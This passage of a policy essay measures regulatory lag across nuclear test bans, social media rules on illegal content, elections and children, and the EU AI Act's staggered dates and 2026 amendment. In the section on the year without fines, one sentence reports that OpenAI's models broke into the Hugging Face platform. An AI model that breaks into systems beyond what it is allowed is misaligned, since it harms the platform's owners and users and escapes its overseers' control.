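| China | 0 | 23 | 0 | 22 |
| India, Pakistan, North Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 459 | 69 | 91 | 1,437 |

The treaty sharply reduced fallout, the hazard that Bravo had made public, but it did not slow testing. The three treaty states averaged about 31 tests a year up to the end of 1962 and about 42 a year from 1963 to 1992. France and China never joined and kept testing in the open air, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

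Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty also weakened the campaign for a complete ban, because it removed the part of the arms race that people could see and feared most. This seems right, and any partial rule carries the same risk. The American ban on CFC sprays may also have weakened pressure to restrict other uses of CFCs.

The test ban treaty gives each of its three original members a veto over amendments, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten it as the evidence changed. In January 1991 a conference considered a proposal from six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, to extend the ban to underground tests. The United States had made clear that it would block the change. By then the only other limit in force was a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The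 two governments had signed it in 1974 and taken 16 years to ratify it.

### A complete ban that nine states can block

Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in January 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and most nuclear powers had paused testing. The conference could adopt a text only by consensus, and in August 1996 India refused to agree. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it on 10 September. *30 years later* (2026), an article from the international physicians' group IPPNW, describes this unusual route. States began signing the resulting Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 24 September.

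The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It will enter into force 180 days after ratification by 44 named states, which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia wanted this rule because they did not want to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to test. The rule lets any of the 44 states block the treaty, and the negotiators adopted it after India had objected to being on the list and said it would not sign.

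By September 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small tests. Russia ratified in 2000, but on 2 November 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed the law withdrawing its ratification, which he said put Russia in the same position as the United States. Russian officials still blame the United States for the treaty's failure to enter into force, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный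 временем* (2026).

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states to enter into force. Under that rule, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would have entered into force around 2001, though it would not have bound the countries that stayed out. Its drafters wanted it to cover every important state, so they required all of those states to ratify it. Thirty years later, it is still not in force.

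| Step | Date | Years from Castle Bravo | Years from the Trinity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nehru's call for a standstill | 2 April 1954 | 0.1 | 8.7 |
| Talks open and the voluntary pause begins | 31 October 1958 | 4.7 | 13.3 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty signed | 5 August 1963 | 9.4 | 18.1 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty in force | 10 October 1963 | 9.6 | 18.2 |
| 150-kiloton limit in force | 11 December 1990 | 36.8 | 45.4 |
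| CTBT opened for signature | 24 September 1996 | 42.6 | 51.2 |
| CTBT in force | Not by December 2026 | More than 72 | More than 81 |

There is no separate figure for a first national law because the governments that would have written it were carrying out the tests. The best figure for fallout is 9.6 years. The complete ban is not yet binding, so its wait is right-censored at a minimum of 72 years. Part of that wait concerns a different hazard, since underground tests spread little fallout and the main argument against them is that they help countries develop new weapons. Nehru raised both dangers in 1954, so Bravo is still a reasonable starting point for the count.

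### Threats to resume testing

Most testing has stopped without a binding rule. The United States last tested in 1992, France and China in 1996, and India and Pakistan in 1998. North Korea, the only country to test this century, last did so in 2017. A state that has signed a treaty has a duty under international law not to defeat its purpose before it enters into force, but the state can escape this duty by announcing that it will not ratify.

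This restraint came under strain in late 2025, when President Donald Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast on arms control, that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing the weapons. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements from his administration did not settle the question. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Experts interviewed by Losey (2025, *Experts*) expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and catch up on knowledge the United States already has.

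Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The evidence is inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association. The CTBT's monitoring network already operates provisionally and works better than its designers expected. In 2006 it detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than one kiloton. The explosions now in dispute may be thousands of times smaller than the Hiroshima-size ones that governments were arguing about in 1960.

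Inspections might settle the Lop Nur dispute, but the CTBT allows them only once it is in force. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites in the meantime. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was pressing China for such visits in October 2026. A week earlier, the US nuclear weapons agency had set off a large underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

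## Social media and its harms to users

The harms of social media have no obvious starting date like the one the Castle Bravo test gave fallout. Since Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, people have blamed it and its rivals for spreading illegal material, helping outsiders manipulate elections and damaging children's mental health. Each of these hazards has its own first warning and its own first law. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms children's mental health, so the starting date for that hazard is contested.

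### Illegal content and incitement

The Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organization in Los Angeles, had tracked extremist websites since the 1990s. On 13 May 2009 it published a report on social media, which described militants and hate groups recruiting through Facebook, MySpace and YouTube. The report drew on more than 10,000 websites, groups, videos and games. Anyone could look up this material, so the report's publication is a reasonable point from which to measure the time to a binding rule.

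Under an EU directive of 2000, a website could lose its protection from liability if it knew about an illegal post and left it up, but no regulator could fine a company for handling complaints badly in general. In 2015 Germany's justice minister, Heiko Maas, got Facebook, Google and Twitter to promise to review most complaints within 24 hours. In early 2017 official monitors, acting as ordinary users, tested the promise by reporting criminal posts. YouTube removed 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%.

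The German parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act that June. It gave large social networks 24 hours to remove plainly illegal posts and usually seven days for less obvious ones, with fines of up to €50 million. The act entered into force on 1 October 2017, 8.4 years after the Wiesenthal Center's report. The lag is 2.1 years if counted from Maas's first complaint to Facebook in August 2015.

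Germany's law did not protect people in countries that had no such law. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began the campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. UN investigators later found that people had used Facebook heavily to spread hatred of the Rohingya. Activists had been warning the company about this since at least 2014.

### Election manipulation

In January 2010, nine fake Twitter accounts sent 929 messages in a little over two hours attacking Martha Coakley, a candidate for the US Senate in Massachusetts. Panagiotis Metaxas and Eni Mustafaraj, computer scientists at Wellesley College, traced the accounts and presented their findings that April in *From Obscurity to Prominence in Minutes*. They estimated that the messages could have reached about 60,000 people. Most histories of this hazard begin with the Russian influence campaign during the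 2016 presidential election, which US intelligence agencies described in a public report in January 2017.

France adopted one of the first national laws against the practice in late 2018. In the three months before a national election, large platforms must disclose who paid to promote political content, and a judge can order them to stop the spread of plainly false claims. The law took effect 8.7 years after the Massachusetts paper but 2.0 years after the American intelligence report.

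The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on reports of illegal posts. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, including risks to elections and to children. The European Commission proposed the act in December 2020. It entered into force on 16 November 2022, 1.9 years after the proposal and 12.6 years after the Massachusetts paper. It applied in full from 17 February 2024, though the largest platforms had to comply some months earlier. The EU later used a similar staggered schedule for AI. The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, fining X €120 million for misleading verification badges and poor transparency.

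### Children's mental health

On 28 March 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics published a clinical report by Gwenn O'Keeffe and Kathleen Clarke-Pearson on children and social media. Besides bullying and sexual messages, it warned of "Facebook depression" in young people who spent a lot of time on social media sites. Critics said at the time that little research supported the term, so the report barely qualifies as a first credible warning.

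The evidence better supports dating recognition of the hazard to 14 November 2017, when the psychologist Jean Twenge and three colleagues published a study based on surveys of hundreds of thousands of American teenagers. The study showed that depressive symptoms had risen since 2010 and that teenagers who spent more time on screens were more likely to report them. The United States government officially acknowledged the risk on 23 May 2023, when the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory.

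China had a binding rule before Australia passed the first blanket ban on accounts for children. Its revised law on the protection of minors, in force since June 2021, requires social networks to offer controls on the time and money that children spend. Britain's Online Safety Act, which became law on 26 October 2023, requires platforms to keep children away from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These duties applied only from 25 July 2025, because the regulator, Ofcom, first had to consult on detailed codes.

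Australia's parliament passed its social media minimum age law on 29 November 2024, eight days after the government introduced it. In its *Submission to the social media minimum age bill*, the Burnet Institute, a health research body, had asked for a trial phase and more evidence first. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Nearly all of the Australian delay came before there was a bill, so slow legislative procedure, which writers on the pacing problem give as one cause of regulatory lag, explains almost none of it.

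The table gives the lag in years from each hazard's first warning, which came in May 2009 for illegal content, April 2010 for elections and March 2011 for children's mental health.

| Hazard | Rule | Adopted | In force | Fully applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | German Network Enforcement Act | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Illegal content | EU Digital Services Act | 13.4 | 13.5 | 14.8 |
| Election manipulation | French law of 2018 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
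| Election manipulation | EU Digital Services Act | 12.4 | 12.6 | 13.8 |
| Children's mental health | Chinese law on minors | 9.6 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Children's mental health | UK Online Safety Act, child-safety duties | 12.5 | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| Children's mental health | Australian minimum age | 13.7 | 13.7 | 14.7 |

The delay for children's mental health depends most on the starting date. Australia's minimum age for social media took effect 14.7 years after the pediatricians' report, 8.1 years after Twenge's study and 2.6 years after the Surgeon General's advisory. China's rule was already two years old when the advisory was published.

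### The dispute over the evidence

Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that social media and smartphones caused much of the rise in teenage depression and self-harm since the early 2010s. The rise was steepest among girls and began around the time smartphones and Instagram became common. Many other things changed in those years, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

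Some of the better evidence comes from a natural experiment. Facebook spread through American colleges one at a time between 2004 and 2006, so the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students who had just gained access with students who were still waiting. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), they found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job does. But those students were mostly adults, and Facebook had no news feed in 2005.

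Facebook's own researchers had also found that about a third of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The public learned of this only in September 2021, from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. The documents show that the company had reason for concern before most lawmakers did.

Skeptics point out that the average effect looks tiny. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed data on more than 350,000 adolescents. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being, and its link with well-being was only slightly stronger than the link between eating potatoes and well-being. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, adds that unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media,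 rather than the reverse. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

Haidt and Twenge reply that such averages mix boys with girls and television with Instagram, and that the link is clearly stronger among girls who use social media heavily. They also argue that comparing users with non-users misses harm to a whole group. If everyone else in a class socializes online, the one girl without an account may be lonely too. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because non-users no longer show what life without social media would be like.

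The evidence that social media harms some adolescents is stronger than the evidence that it caused the general rise in depression. Harm to some adolescents is enough to defend Britain's requirement that platforms keep suicide and self-harm material away from children, even if the average effect of social media is close to zero. A ban on accounts for everyone under 16 needs a larger or more widespread harm to justify it.

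Lawmakers left a generation of children exposed for a decade or more if Haidt is right. But if the skeptics are right, a ban in 2013 would have been a mistake, because it would have cut some teenagers off from their friends and made adults prove their age, with little benefit to anyone's health. Later measurements confirmed the 1974 warning about CFCs, and recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than biologists had feared. The dispute about social media is still open more than 15 years after the pediatricians' report, partly because the product keeps changing. The report predates endless feeds of short videos, and findings about one design may not apply to the next.

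### The United States

American platforms gained legal protection before most of their users joined. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. An earlier court had found a rival that did not check its content not liable. Congress did not want to punish companies for moderating, so in February 1996 it passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, a platform is not legally the publisher of what its users post, and it may remove material in good faith without becoming liable for the rest.

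Courts have read Section 230 broadly, and it blocks most lawsuits against platforms over users' posts. It does not block federal criminal prosecutions or copyright claims, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking. A 2025 federal law also sets a binding rule for one narrow kind of content. It gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent.

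The main federal law on children online, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, requires parental consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13. Most platforms therefore set their minimum age at 13, and for years many checked age only by asking new users for a date of birth. The act took effect in April 2000, almost 11 years before the pediatricians' warning, so counting it would produce a negative lag, as with the Hague ban on gas shells. It also concerns data, not mental health.

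The Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care over features that harm minors, passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. The Regulatory Review's *Access Bans and Safety by Design* reports that in June 2026 the House passed a different bill that kept parts of the Senate bill but dropped the duty of care. Unless the Senate agrees to that bill or another, the federal case remains without a binding rule after more than 15 years, and its full length is unknown.

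States have tried to fill the gap with their own laws, but judges have blocked many of them. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, ruling that the First Amendment also protects children's access to speech. Federal judges struck down Arkansas's law requiring parental consent for social media accounts in March 2025 and a similar Ohio law in April. But that August the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its own law while a lawsuit continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

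Some US states now regulate platform design instead of access. Nebraska began enforcing a design code for children's services in July 2026. *Countries move to ban social media for children* (Ayobami, 2026) reports that California's governor signed a law on 10 September that bans addictive features for users under 16 from early 2027. Researchers at UC Davis who catalog these state laws say that American lawmakers are more hesitant than those abroad to propose outright bans.

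Lawsuits over design also offer a way around Section 230, because the complaint is about the company's product, not what users post. In an $18 billion settlement, Meta agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers across Facebook and Instagram. It also agreed to block them by default from midnight to 6 a.m. and to mute notifications during school hours, Social Media Today reports. A settlement can be enforceable, but it binds only the company that signs it.

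### Age limits spread in 2026

More than 60 countries were formally considering age restrictions by October 2026, but only seven had put them into practice, according to *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026). Perrino lists eleven countries that had passed or implemented a restriction: Australia, Brazil, China, Egypt, Gabon, Indonesia, Malaysia, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. The rules differ a great deal, and not all of them are bans. Since March, for example, Brazil has required platforms to link the accounts of users under 16 to their parents' accounts.

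Turkey's parliament banned social media for children under 15 on 24 April, and the United Arab Emirates approved the same age limit on 18 June, according to a Reuters summary in Hiru News, *From Australia to Europe, countries move to curb children's social media access* (2026). Britain's government announced a ban for under-16s on 15 June, but it was not yet binding. The government planned to approve it by Christmas and apply it around spring 2027.

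In two other cases, an adopted rule failed to take effect. France's parliament approved a social media ban for under-15s in July, but its top court blocked the ban on 14 August as an infringement of free expression. Malaysia announced that its ban had begun on 1 June, but Perrino writes that social media companies refused to check government identity documents as required, and that the government quietly moved the date to January 2027.

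In September the European Commission proposed banning children under 13 from social media and allowing only limited, supervised access until 15. If it passes, the proposal would override the separate plans of member states such as Greece, which intends to ban social media for under-15s from January 2027. OECD's *The push for social media age restrictions is spreading fast* (2026) found in April that almost all laws and proposals set the limit at 15 or 16, and suggested that Australia's choice had become the reference point for the debate. New research seems unlikely to explain this convergence. International Center for Law & Economics' *Social Media Bans and the Problem of One-Size-Fits-All Policy* argues that the restrictions are spreading while the evidence remains uncertain.

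### Early results from Australia

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 and their parents just before the ban applied and again about three months later (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). The share of children with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Use fell less, because children can watch videos without logging in or borrow someone else's account. The share who had used at least one restricted platform went from about 86% to 81%, and daily use went from 61% to 58%.

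*Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study in the medical journal *BMJ*, found much the same. It followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover.

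Children could mostly keep their accounts without clever tricks. Among those who still had accounts in the eSafety survey, half said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older. Only about 7% of children reported using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Social Media Today reports that platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts were probably spare or dormant.

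The surveys found little or no change in children's well-being. This is weak evidence for either side of the scientific dispute, since most of the children were still on social media. The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, which matters if Haidt is right that peer pressure keeps children online. But among children who used social media, the share whose parents did not know about it rose from 23% to 33%. Neither survey had a comparison group in a country without a ban, so other causes could explain some of these changes.

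A platform that fails to take reasonable steps can be fined up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million). In March 2026 the regulator named Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube as possible violators (eSafety, *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*). By October the government was preparing to sue their owners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026). In November the High Court heard challenges to the ban from Reddit and a rights group, the Digital Freedom Project. They argue that it violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

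## The EU AI Act and its staggered dates of application

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first duties applied six months later, and the last of its main duties are due to apply in August 2028, four years after entry into force. That is longer than the EU took to negotiate the law. The EU's Digital Services Act applied in full 15 months after it entered into force.

### From White Paper to law

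The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, first took a voluntary approach to AI. In April 2019, an expert group it had appointed published non-binding ethics guidelines. The Commission changed course in February 2020 with a White Paper outlining a possible binding law, and proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, then negotiated the text. They disagreed on many points, including the law's scope and enforcement, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

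Negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council approved it unanimously on 21 May. The Official Journal published the law on 12 July, and it entered into force 20 days later.

The Act entered into force 3.3 years after the proposal and 4.4 years after the White Paper. Both figures understate the full regulatory lag, because journalists and researchers had warned about some uses of AI before the Commission did. In May 2016, for example, the American news organization ProPublica published an analysis of software that courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labeled Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The Act entered into force 8.2 years after that analysis.

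### Risk tiers and a late addition

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It prohibits a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring (rating people on their behavior or character). It allows high-risk systems if their makers meet requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. High-risk systems include those for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and those that serve a safety function in products that already need outside safety checks under EU law, such as many medical devices. Chatbots and deepfakes are mainly subject to transparency requirements, and the Act sets no specific requirements for most other AI, such as spam filters.

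This scheme depends on knowing what a system is for. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write a poem, a contract or a computer program, so it did not fit the 2021 proposal well. The member governments had noticed this problem before ChatGPT made it widely known. Their common position, adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI but left the details for later.

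Parliament went further in June 2023 and asked for specific duties on the developers of these models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued instead for codes of conduct, at first without sanctions, because they feared binding rules would hold back European developers. The final text has two levels of binding rules. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft and attack. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

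These duties applied from August 2025, 2.7 years after ChatGPT's release. The high-risk rules, the core of the original proposal, will apply more than two years later. The slow negotiation accidentally helped, because the bill was still open and legislators could add a chapter to deal with ChatGPT. If the EU had finished the Act in 2022, it would have needed an amendment.

### The dates of application

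The table shows the original dates and the current ones, which reflect an amendment that the EU adopted in July 2026.

| Rule | Original date | Current date | Postponement | Years from the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | None | 3.8 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None | 4.3 |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None | 5.3 |
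| Most transparency duties, including for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None | 5.3 |
| Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months | 5.6 |
| Prohibitions on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | New rule | 5.6 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | 6.6 |
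| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months | 7.3 |

Most software that predicts reoffending falls under the rules for listed uses. The lag from ProPublica's 2016 description of the hazard to the application of these rules is therefore 11.5 years, 3.3 years longer than the lag to the Act's entry into force.

*Recital 179*, a part of the Act's preamble published by the European Commission, explains the original schedule. Legislators wanted the prohibitions to apply early because they considered the risks unacceptable, and the prohibitions could influence civil lawsuits even without an authority to enforce them. The duties on general-purpose models also came early because the technology was advancing and spreading quickly.

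The high-risk rules needed more preparation. The Act's requirements are broad, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards bodies have to turn them into specifications that an engineer can test. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Some products also need a check by an independent inspection body, which a national authority must first approve. The legislators therefore told member states to set up their authorities by August 2025, a year before the first high-risk rules were due.

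### Duties without fines

A rule can apply before anyone can punish a breach of it. The Act's general provisions on penalties began to apply six months after the first prohibitions did. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission announced that enforcement of the prohibitions would begin in August 2026, 18 months after they took effect.

For a full year, providers of general-purpose models owed duties but the Commission could not fine them. The preamble called for a code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the duties, by 2 May 2025. It came out on 10 July, so providers had only about three weeks to use it before the duties applied. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

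In July 2026, near the end of the year without fines, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He urged the Commission's AI Office to use its powers more actively.

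Those powers took effect on 2 August. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its capacity to use them is modest. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

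For general-purpose models, the time to a binding rule can defensibly be measured to entry into force in 2024, application in 2025 or enforcement in 2026. Entry into force is the least informative of the three, much as it was for the Vienna Convention, although the AI Act, unlike the convention, included its duties and dates from the start.

### The amendment of July 2026

Preparations for the high-risk rules fell behind. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. According to 高, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for supervising the market by March 2026, although the notifications were due in August 2025.

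On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the high-risk rules and tying their new dates to when standards or other compliance support became available. Once the Commission confirmed that the support was ready, companies would have six more months for listed uses and twelve for regulated products. If it was never ready, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

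Critics from different sides preferred fixed dates. One official opinion warned that movable dates could undermine legal certainty and affect fundamental rights, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The technology trade association CCIA Europe proposed fixing the two dates that the Commission had set as its outer limits, and Parliament and the Council adopted them. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan for, but they remove the chance that the rules would start sooner if the standards came early.

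Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and their presidents signed it on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, six days before the rules for listed uses would have applied. The EU took 39 months to get the AI Act from proposal to entry into force, but only eight to amend it. The comparison is imperfect because a short amendment is easier to negotiate than a new law, but it shows that the same institutions can pass a law in well under a year when they agree and face a deadline. This suggests that the AI Act took 39 months more because of disagreement than because of slow procedure.

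The amendment left much of the Act's schedule unchanged. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the amendment did not suspend the existing prohibitions or the duties on general-purpose models, and most transparency duties still applied from 2 August 2026. It did change some of the Act's substance. For example, it moved industrial machinery out of the ordinary high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

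The amendment also made the Act stricter in one respect. New prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). They cover AI systems that create realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system designed for these purposes, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

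The Commission's proposal did not include these prohibitions. Legislators added them after users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced large numbers of sexualized images of real people around the start of 2026. The ban applied less than a year after that scandal, but the hazard was much older. In June 2019, 7.4 years before the ban applied, an app called DeepNude caused an international outcry by turning photographs of clothed women into fake nudes.

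### Arguments for and against the delay

The best argument for postponement is that companies could not prepare for requirements that nobody had finished defining. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from a technology industry association, argued that the standards would not be ready, the official guidance was still pending and several countries were still setting up their authorities. A company that guessed at the requirements might have had to redesign its product when the standards arrived. The Act lets the Commission write substitute specifications if standards are late, but according to the preamble to the amendment, those were delayed too.

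The problem was harder for companies whose products need an outside inspection, because they might have had no lawful way to sell them if no inspector had been approved. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of testing and certification companies, said in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that the system could not fully function until member states set up their authorities.

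The estimated savings are modest. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, or roughly 15 to 45 cents for each person in the EU. The Commission expected about half of the whole package's savings to come from a different change, which relaxed a duty to make sure that staff understand AI. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. An assessment might have compared the savings with the harm that the rules would have prevented in the meantime.

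Consumer and civil rights groups objected that the delay leaves people unprotected. European laws on discrimination and personal data already give people some protection when an employer or a bank uses AI, but they mostly help after something has gone wrong, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. The high-risk rules are supposed to catch faults before a system reaches the market.

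The postponement will also affect some people long after 2027. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), the signed text of the amendment, exempts systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules applied, unless the maker significantly changes the design. One unit lawfully sold before then is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the amendment gives companies 16 more months to qualify for listed uses. Software makers change their products often, so many exemptions may not last long. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

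Another objection is that the delay rewards lobbying. Companies that paid to be ready by August 2026 gained nothing over competitors that waited and asked for more time. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, argued that large technology companies had shaped the Commission's proposals. Even if they had, the standards were still missing. But companies help to draft those standards, so a start date that depended on the standards would have given industry some control over when the rules began. Parliament and the Council removed most of that risk by fixing the dates.

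The case for delay is stronger for regulated products than for listed uses, although listed uses got the longer postponement. Among listed uses, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may currently need an outside inspection body. Makers of hiring or credit-scoring software can assess their own compliance, so the shortage of inspectors was no obstacle for them. They did lack standards, but some of their duties, such as keeping records and giving customers clear instructions, depend less on technical standards than the duties on accuracy and cybersecurity do. The official opinion that Kennedys describes suggested keeping the original dates for some duties, including transparency. Applying the simpler requirements on time and postponing the rest would have protected people sooner at little extra cost.

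The preamble to the amendment calls on the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time to avoid further delays. The EU also delayed its 2017 regulation on medical devices, which was due to apply in May 2020. Legislators first postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. In 2023 they gave many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, largely because there were too few approved inspection bodies to certify them in time.

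## First binding AI rules in China, the EU, the US and the UK

China's rules for chatbots and other generative AI took effect in August 2023, two years before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply. In the United States, several states have passed AI laws, but Congress has not passed a general one. Britain has mostly relied on existing laws and regulators. The difference in timing between these governments depends on which documents count as rules, and on whether the count starts from the release of a new product or from a warning about it.

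### Six milestones, four governments

A study published online in 2026 tried to put all four on the same scale. Its author picked six advances in AI, including the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a milestone in driverless cars, and AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. For each advance and each government, the study records three dates. T0 is the announcement of the capability, T1 is the first official recognition of it, and T2 is the first binding rule that covers it. The total lag has two parts:

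T2 − T0 = (T1 − T0) + (T2 − T1)

The study calls T1 − T0 the recognition lag and T2 − T1 the response lag. The recognition lag can be negative. For ChatGPT in the EU, T1 is the Commission's proposal of April 2021, 19 months before the product came out. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply 32 months after the release, so the response lag is 51 months. The study concludes from cases like this that governments often notice a capability quickly and then take a long time to make binding law. The European example supports that conclusion less well than it seems, because in 2021 the Commission had recognized AI in general, not chatbots, and its proposal had no rules for general-purpose models.

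The study's observation period ends on 31 December 2025. No government had a rule aimed at biological tools like AlphaFold 2 by then, so all four of those cases are right-censored. For driverless cars, China took nine and a half months and the United States took 24 months. The study gives no median for the United States or Britain because each had too many unfinished cases.

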